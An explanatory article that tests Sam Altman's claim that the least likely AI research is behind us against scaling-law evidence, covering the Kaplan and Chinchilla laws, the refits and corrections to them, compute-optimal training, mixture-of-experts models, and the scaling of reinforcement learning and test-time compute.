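# Scaling laws and the claim that the hardest AI research is behind us

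## Altman's claim and the terms needed to test it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of text it learned from and the computation used to train it. Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Since about 2020, researchers have found that prediction errors fall in a regular way as these three quantities increase. AI companies therefore had a reason to pay for ever larger training runs, because they could estimate part of the result in advance. It remains an open question whether further increases will keep producing more capable systems or whether progress will eventually require new ideas.

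In June 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways". He continued, "The least-likely part of the work is behind us". He wrote that the insights that led to GPT-4 (a 2023 language model) and o3 (a 2025 model that writes out long reasoning before it answers) were "hard-won, but will take us very far".

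The "singularity" usually means a break at which machine intelligence overtakes people and progress becomes impossible to predict. Altman argued for a gradual version, in which one new ability after another becomes routine (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He named several processes that would drive it. Existing AI tools help researchers find further insights and build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Altman also expected revenue to pay for more data centres and, later, robots to build more robots. He described the whole process as "one smooth curve" and wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

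### Three propositions

Altman's two sentences contain three separate propositions:

- (a) AI systems already exceed people in many ways.
- (b) The least likely steps towards much more capable AI have already happened.
- (c) The methods already known will carry progress much further.

Proposition (a) is about the present, and as worded it can hardly be false, since even a pocket calculator exceeds people in one way. A testable version would specify the tasks, the people, and the time and tools each side gets. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman said in a later talk at Stanford that language models surpass people in some areas but "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment. The evidence that bears on (a) comes from direct comparisons of people and systems on the same tasks under the same conditions,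 and from studies of what happens when people use the systems at work.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for measured output. Altman cited scientists who say that AI has made them two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages had not risen as much, but his comparison doesn't measure output either. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the exchange along with the obvious reply that pay follows output slowly and incompletely.

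Proposition (b) is about the odds as people judged them beforehand. Altman's other remarks that month support this reading. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said of OpenAI's decision to aim for human-level AI that "99% of the world thought we were crazy", and spoke of "how improbable it seemed at the time". He recalled that the founders almost didn't start, and that Elon Musk, a co-founder, later put the company's chance of success at zero.

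How hard something is differs from how likely it is to succeed. Building a large bridge to a proven design is hard, slow and expensive, but the bridge will very probably work. A simple trick may take an afternoon to try and still be very unlikely to be found, because nobody thinks of trying it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post of November 2026, that machine learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years". So the claim that the *hardest* research is behind us goes further than what Altman wrote, because he called the past insights hard-won but did not compare their difficulty with that of the work to come.

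It also does not follow from (b) that the remaining work is likely to succeed. Suppose the decisive past step had a 10% chance of success, and five independent steps remain, each with a 60% chance. The past step was the least likely to succeed, yet the chance that all five remaining steps succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is lower still. A more generous reading of "part of the work" compares everything done so far with everything still to do. On that reading, (b) does imply that the remaining work as a whole has better odds, but not that known methods are enough to complete it.

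So (b) can be true while (c) is false if the current methods run out and researchers then find a replacement, as they were always fairly likely to. Altman has predicted something close to such a replacement. In early 2026 he said he would bet that another architecture remains to be found, as large an improvement as the transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) was over the LSTM (an older design that processes text one step at a time). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts a discovery without saying that progress depends on it, which is a weaker claim than the one in Marcus's title. Altman was also optimistic at the time. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks*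 (2026), he told students in February that current sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the newspaper defines as AI that learns and applies knowledge at least as well as people do.

Conversely, known methods could deliver many more years of improvement and then leave one obstacle that researchers are less likely to overcome than any before it.

Evidence on (b) is inevitably limited because nobody can rerun the history of the field. Researchers can still check whether experts expected the past breakthroughs, whether several groups reached the same idea independently (a sign that it was likely), and whether AI now shortens the search for new breakthroughs. The odds of the remaining steps are even harder to estimate, since nobody has a list of them.

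Scaling research addresses only proposition (c). Altman did not say how far "very far" is or by when, and "known methods" needs a definition. Here it covers larger models trained on more data, further training on tasks, more computation per answer, and gradual refinements of all these. It excludes a replacement for the transformer on the scale that Altman bet on. The relevant evidence is controlled training runs, trends across released models, and the supply of text, chips, power and money. Altman has kept to this proposition. In the Stanford talk that The Decoder covered, he said that betting against the scaling of language models feels "quite misguided".

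### Tokens, parameters and compute

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into **tokens**, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. Researchers measure the amount of training data, D, in tokens.

**Parameters** are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count, N, is the model's size. Most are arranged in large grids. A grid that turns one list of 1,000 numbers into another list of 1,000 has 1,000 × 1,000, or one million, parameters. A model with a thousand such grids has one billion parameters in them.

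**Compute**, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In training, the computer must also work out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, and this takes about four more. Hence the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

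For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens (about 170,000 novels), the formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute. The formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which matter for very long texts. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones.

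Using the finished model takes only the first two operations per parameter. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. This is called inference compute, and it grows with the amount of reasoning the model writes before it answers.

### Loss and perplexity

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The **loss** at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Three positions with these losses have an average loss of 1.03. Researchers compute this average over a large body of text kept out of training, and they also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

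**Perplexity** is e raised to the power of the loss, which undoes the logarithm. A loss of 1.03 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.03, or 2.8, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Models with similar losses can have very different abilities. Pachocki gives log-perplexities on OpenAI's own collection of computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. A reader could not have predicted from the first two figures that a model near the third would be capable of research mathematics, and OpenAI concedes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities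 would come with a given loss.

A model's loss depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens, so a loss of 0.8 from one company and 0.9 from another may not show which model is better. Loss also cannot fall to zero, because some words cannot be predicted with certainty. After the words "the coin came up", the best a model can do is give "heads" a probability of 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69 at that position. The average of this unavoidable loss over a whole body of text is called the irreducible loss. Its true value is unknown for anyone's data, including OpenAI's.

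### Pretraining and post-training

**Pretraining** is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, and it produces a base model. **Post-training** is all the training after that. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely.

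Suppose a base model solves a certain type of algebra problem in 2 attempts out of 16. Reinforcement learning on thousands of similar problems might raise that to 12 out of 16, while the model's loss on ordinary text could stay the same or even get slightly worse. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of his preferred measure, perplexity, which step-by-step reasoning does not lower even though it greatly increases what a model can do. Models can therefore quickly become more useful while their loss stays flat, and a falling loss does not guarantee that any particular skill improves.

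### Power laws and logarithmic axes

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss and compute the form is L = a × C^(−b), where a is a constant and b is the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − b × log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Plot a power law with both axes logarithmic and it comes out straight.

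The straight line on logarithmic axes represents diminishing returns. On ordinary axes it becomes a curve that drops and then flattens, because each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Progress looks steady from year to year only while developers keep multiplying their compute, so Altman's "smooth curve" of exponential progress needs exponential growth in the inputs or in the efficiency with which developers use them.

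Irreducible loss adds a further trap. The invented figures below compare a pure power law with one that flattens towards a floor of 1.0.

| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.05 | Loss with a floor of 1.0, exponent 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

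Ordinary measurement noise would prevent someone who had trained only the three smallest models from telling the two laws apart. But at a million times the compute, the laws' predictions differ by more than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do on OpenAI's scale. So a good fit over a short range of compute is weak evidence that a law holds far beyond that range.

### Two expectations

One view is that the known methods will keep working, with loss staying close to the scaling-law trend, models gaining new abilities, and AI tools speeding up research. Altman still held this view in December 2026. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports him saying that progress had accelerated during the year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. The rival view is that progress will stall because returns shrink or because text, chips, power or money run short.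 Further progress would then depend on a new idea, and nobody can forecast when that will come.

A slowdown would not by itself prove the second view right, because developers can slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as expecting the near-term limits on progress to be "around monitorability and alignment", meaning whether people can see what a system is doing and whether it does what they intend.

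Continued progress is ambiguous as well. GPT-4 and o3, the two systems Altman named, lie on his single curve, but the step between them included a change of method, from predicting text alone to heavy reinforcement learning on reasoning. From outside, a series of well-timed new ideas can look exactly like one old idea that keeps working. To tell which is happening, researchers have to hold the method fixed and change only the model's size, data and compute.

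## Training experiments: how loss falls with parameters, data and compute

In a scaling study, researchers fix one network design, one body of text and one training procedure. They then train dozens or hundreds of small models that differ only in size and in the number of tokens they learn from. They record each model's loss on text it has not seen, fit a formula to the results, and use it to predict the loss of a far larger model. The prediction is tested when someone trains that larger model and measures its loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that trying out many large configurations would cost too much, so developers make their choices using small, cheap runs and use the formula to extrapolate to larger ones.

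In 2017, Hestness and colleagues showed that error falls as a power law as the amount of data grows. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, credit them and a 2020 team at OpenAI with laying the foundation of research on scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues found that data has to grow faster than model size, while the OpenAI team found that it can grow more slowly. This disagreement later shaped how companies spent their training budgets.

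### Kaplan: put the compute into size

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team left embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers, out of the parameter count because the curves of loss against parameters looked cleaner without them.

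They found three power laws, each for the case in which only one input is scarce:

- With plenty of data and training time, loss falls with parameters as L = (N₀/N)^0.076.
- With a large model and limited data, loss falls with tokens as L = (D₀/D)^0.095.
- With limited compute and the best model size for each budget, loss falls as L = (C₀/C)^0.050.

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants that depend on how the software splits text into tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%. The compute law held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute.

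The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. The type of network mattered more, since LSTMs, the older design, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on the later ones. A scaling law therefore describes one architecture and can't be used to predict how a replacement would perform.

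Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model 29 times larger on 3.5 times the text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out an apparent contradiction, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The explanation is that larger models learn more from each token. On a fixed compute budget, it was therefore best to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually have reached.

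Developers acted on this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The AI laboratory DeepMind trained its 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, on the same number of tokens.

### Chinchilla: grow both together

Another DeepMind team then found that these models were far too large for their compute budgets. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between parameters and tokens.

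One way to find the best model size for a compute budget was to train each size for four different lengths of time and note which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and train models of many sizes with each. A model that is too small for its budget can't represent enough of the patterns in the text, and one that is too large runs out of compute before it has trained on enough text. Within each budget, loss therefore falls and then rises as model size increases. The team fitted a parabola to each budget's losses and took its lowest point as the best size.

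The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses at once:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow. Kaplan's three laws contain no E, although his team knew that the loss had to level off above zero.

All three methods gave nearly the same result. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.73. With a hundred times the compute, a developer should therefore build a model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times the text. The optimum was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which is 20 billion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and 3.7 trillion for one the size of GPT-3. GPT-3 itself was trained on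 less than a tenth of that.

The team then tested the advice at Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, for which the fits gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

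Chinchilla differed from the larger model in more than size and amount of training data. It used a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. But these differences are small compared with a fourfold cut in size, and Chinchilla did better on almost every test. The result confirmed a prediction about which of two models would do better, which is a weaker test than predicting the loss accurately. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales.

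### Why the two studies disagreed

Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's team measured the same relationship but obtained exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 respectively. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's team used one long schedule for all runs, so the shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down.

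Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected one feature of the set-up after another. The right comparison for their starting exponent is Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which his team adjusted to the better-known 0.73. The table shows the results on one of their two datasets.

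| Set-up | Exponent of best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for little of the computation in a large model, but in the smallest ones, leaving it out omitted about 90% of the total. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. At low compute budgets, those models therefore trained on more text than was efficient. This made the best model at those budgets look too small, and so made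 the best model size appear to grow too steeply with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay explained the discrepancy, but it made little difference, and the final set-up reached their exponent without decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used algebra to explain much of the disagreement between the two laws. They assumed Chinchilla's formula was true, removed the embedding parameters from the count, and calculated the exponent that a study of Kaplan's range of small models would have found, which was 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

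Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to what was counted, while Porian and colleagues find that warmup and tuning matter about as much. Both trace the error to the smallest models, where a fixed overhead or setting distorts the results most. A straight line fit the small models well, which concealed the bias, and the industry relied on that line for its largest training runs for about two years.

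### The refit

The Chinchilla analysis also contained an error. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, noticed that the formula Hoffmann and colleagues published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods gave 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour.

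The published formula fitted these points badly. Its confidence intervals were also impossibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs. A lead Chinchilla author later confirmed that these problems arose because the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, and so stopped before it found the best constants. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 for publication made the fit even worse.

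The refitted formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected estimate implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The correction therefore strengthened the case for the Chinchilla study's main advice but changed the numbers used to predict loss.

### What ten times the compute buys

The refitted constants make it possible to put a price on progress in pretraining. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, every extra parameter has to be paid for with fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small percentage change in size and an equal change in data have the same effect, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives

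N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) ≈ 0.513 and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) ≈ 0.12

The number of tokens is then D = C/(6N). For 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 96 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Putting both into the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.073 + 0.069, or about 1.960.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss | Gain over previous row |
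|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.073 | 0.069 | 1.960 | |
| 10²⁵ | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.0 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each step reduces the loss by less than the one before. The next step, to 10²⁷ FLOP, would reduce it by only 0.021. The reduction per unit of compute falls much faster. The second step in the table uses ten times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss by two thirds as much, so each unit of compute reduces it by about a fifteenth as much as before.

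The hundredfold increase in the table can look like success or a stall, depending on the measure. It lowers the loss by 4% and the perplexity from 7.1 to 6.6, but it removes 56% of the loss that any model could still remove. People who expect smooth gains and people who expect a plateau can both accept these numbers. They disagree about how much the last few hundredths of loss matter, which can't be calculated from the formula.

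The same constants give Gopher a predicted extra loss of 0.050 from limited size and 0.132 from limited data, so it had too many parameters and too little training data. Chinchilla's figures were nearly balanced, at 0.081 and 0.075. Its predicted total is 0.026 lower, about as much as Gopher's developers would have gained from 2.7 times the compute if they had already been using the best split. Dividing the budget better was a fairly ordinary idea, and it is a good example of the gradual refinements that "known methods" includes.

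### Why developers train past the optimum

A compute-optimal model reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of *training* compute. This definition doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters and adds up for as long as the model stays in service. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a smaller model makes sense when this compute matters, and Hoffmann and colleagues listed needing less of it among Chinchilla's advantages.

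Suppose a developer wants the loss of 1.960 from the first row of the table but with half the parameters, 48 billion. According to the formula, the smaller model needs 4.4 trillion training tokens, or about 90 per parameter, and training it takes 26% more compute. After training, it uses half as much compute per token, so its total compute falls below the larger model's once it has processed about 2.7 trillion tokens, which a popular product can exceed.

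At a quarter of the original size, the model would need 31 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the training compute to reach the target loss. Below about 14 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the loss from limited size alone would exceed the target. These calculations assume that the Chinchilla formula still holds at very high ratios of data to size. They also assume that the developer can find that much fresh text, since the formula treats every token as new and repeated text lowers the loss less.

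Reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate many attempts, and long reasoning before each answer both add to the incentive to train a smaller model on more text. A developer who trains a model on several times the Chinchilla amount of text may therefore still be using the scaling law, but to minimise the combined compute for pretraining and generating text rather than for pretraining alone.

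### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculation also assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token, which mixture-of-experts models do not do. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. Such a model has both a total and an active parameter count, and only the active parameters add to the computation.

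A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, would need 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. That is a twentieth of what an ordinary model with a trillion parameters would need for the same data. The model has 200 tokens per active parameter but only 10 per total parameter, so whether it exceeds the rule of 20 tokens per parameter depends on which count is used. The active count understates the model's capacity, because the inactive experts also store useful information, and the total count overstates its training compute.

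A proper scaling law for mixture-of-experts models needs at least one more variable. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an early attempt from 2022, in which Clark and colleagues modelled loss as a function of model size and the number of experts, and found that extra experts help less as models grow. But Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's team had, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this made the experts look less useful than they are. The two-variable formula was not fitted to mixture-of-experts models, so using it for them is an extrapolation with either parameter count.

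### How far the fits can be trusted

Chinchilla's recommended split between parameters and data has held up well under checking. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the original paper's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%. They refitted the law with each reading, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They then introduced deliberate errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, and random noise mostly widened the uncertainty. Adding a constant to every count made the fitted exponent α range from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio drift with compute, because a constant changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Leaving out the embeddings causes roughly this kind of error, which helps explain why Kaplan's study got the split wrong.

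The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues (2024), who found that better data lowers it, and Lovelace and colleagues note that it varies between studies with different datasets and training set-ups. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that a different way of setting up the network uses parameters more efficiently. If so, the best ratio might not stay constant as compute grows.

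The fitting methods have drawn more serious criticism. The valley method, perhaps the most widely used of Chinchilla's three, treats each valley as a parabola, which is only an approximation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) tests the method on noise-free simulated experiments, where the right answer is known, and finds systematic biases. It traces errors in extrapolation to the design of the experiments and finds the same flaws in prominent published studies, though it can't determine precisely how much harm they did.

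Barkeshli and colleagues object to the formula itself. In their experiments, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β often fits much worse than a separate curve for each fixed model size or dataset, or than a small neural network that learns the relation without a formula. They also show that leaving the irreducible loss out of a fit, as Kaplan did, can understate the exponents by more than a factor of two. When the irreducible loss was included, power laws fitted the fall in loss with data with 50 to 100 times less squared error than exponential curves. The smooth decline is therefore well supported, but the exact formula, which forecasts depend on, is in doubt.

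The original Chinchilla formula and the refit diverge as they are extrapolated further. At 10²¹ FLOP, within the range of the Chinchilla experiments, their predicted losses differ by only 0.01. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the original predicts a loss of 1.795 and the refit 1.880. That gap of 0.085 is larger than the reduction in loss the refit predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, even though both were fitted to largely the same data. The standard error on the refitted floor E is 0.03, about the size of the predicted gain from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecast at that scale therefore needs a wide range to reflect uncertainty in both the floor and the exponents.

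Kaplan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they extended their own laws. At around 10²⁴ FLOP, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed, because they recommended adding so little text as compute grew. They concluded that their laws must fail by then, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that a transformer at that point might have learned everything it could reliably learn from text. But the conflict came mostly from their mistaken recommendation for how to split compute between parameters and data. If data grows as C^0.27, the law for data allows loss to fall only as about C^−0.026, much more slowly than the C^−0.050 that the law for compute predicts. With Chinchilla's split, data grows as C^0.5, so loss can fall as C^−0.048, and the two laws almost agree.

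For a fixed recipe and a fixed mix of data, the experiments are strong evidence that loss will keep falling smoothly somewhat beyond the largest model tested, but much weaker evidence for a precise prediction of loss four or five orders of magnitude beyond it. A developer who changes the data, the tokenizer or the architecture has to fit the law again.

The scaling laws also predict only loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained on their web text improved in parallel on books and Wikipedia, so the gains carry over to other kinds of writing. Usefulness is harder to predict from loss. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, a difference of just over 1%, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. No one could have told from the formula whether to expect a gain of one point or twenty. Kaplan's team warned in 2020 that a smooth decline in loss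 could hide large qualitative changes in what a model can do. Every run described here stopped at the end of pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

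## Experiments on reasoning: reinforcement learning and more computation per answer

After pretraining, developers can spend more compute in two ways. They can train the model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass tests. They can also let the finished model write long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI combined the two in o1, which it announced in September 2024. It published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI increased the reinforcement learning, and also as the model spent more computation on each answer. Both charts had logarithmic compute axes, so each further gain required *multiplying* the compute. The axes had no numbers, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points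 out, so outsiders could not tell how much compute the gains required.

### One training step

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a training step. The training program draws 48 mathematics problems, and the model writes 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. An attempt can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software inserts a message that time is up, and the model has to answer. A program then scores each attempt.

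The training procedure compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. Suppose the model solves a problem in 2 of 16 attempts, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125. Training then makes the text of the successes more likely and that of the failures slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

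Reinforcement learning provides little feedback for the computation it uses. In one step the model may write 11 million tokens and receive 768 scores. In pretraining, 11 million tokens would provide 11 million corrections, one for each prediction. A score also doesn't show which line of a failed solution was wrong. But reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including methods nobody has written down, while pretraining can only imitate existing text.

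### One answer

The trained model answers a question by writing out its reasoning one token at a time, which takes the usual two operations per parameter for each token. It might try a substitution, get a result with the wrong sign and start again. Each new token can draw on everything already written, so the text serves as working memory. Reasoning of 9,000 tokens takes at least 30 times as much computation as an answer of 300, and this extra computation is needed again for every question.

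Developers can also have the model answer the same question many times. If each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that a single attempt is right, is 1%, then 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and 500 give 99%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. The right answer also has to be picked out from the others, which a program that runs tests can do for code. Where no such program exists, a common method is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. If the answer the model gives most often is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to be chosen.

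*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared voting among several attempts with a single longer chain of reasoning on a set of mathematics problems. The longer chain used tokens more efficiently, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts can run at the same time.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small model given more computation per answer could replace a larger one. It used two methods. In one, a second model scored the steps of a solution and guided a search for better ones. In the other, the model adapted its answer as it went along. How well each method worked depended strongly on the difficulty of the question. Matching the use of compute to each question was more than four times as efficient as generating N answers and keeping the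 best-scoring one. With total computation held equal, the small model could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems where it already had some success. This follows from the formula above, since extra attempts help little when a model's chance of success is close to zero.

The trade-off between training and inference compute is also unfavourable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times as much inference compute. In every period of model releases it covers, performance stopped improving past a certain number of tokens. Smaller models gained most from extra tokens on easier tasks, while larger models gained most on harder, longer ones, so on the hardest tasks, generating more tokens is a poor substitute for more training.

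### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to forecast reinforcement learning as others forecast pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and, every 100 training steps, measured the share of attempts at them that succeeded. A power law gave unstable fits, so they used an S-shaped curve:

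R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The team estimated that the success rate for its best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with an error of about 0.02 across three repeated runs. If the fit is right, this model would fail about 39% of its attempts at such problems however long the same training continued.

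The success rate could in principle have kept rising toward 100%, so its leveling off at 61% is an empirical finding, and it makes this curve quite unlike the one for pretraining. In one set of runs B was about 2, which means that a model makes half of its possible gain by C_mid, 90% by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid. In pretraining, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor. Reinforcement learning with a fixed recipe improves a model quickly, but further compute then adds little.

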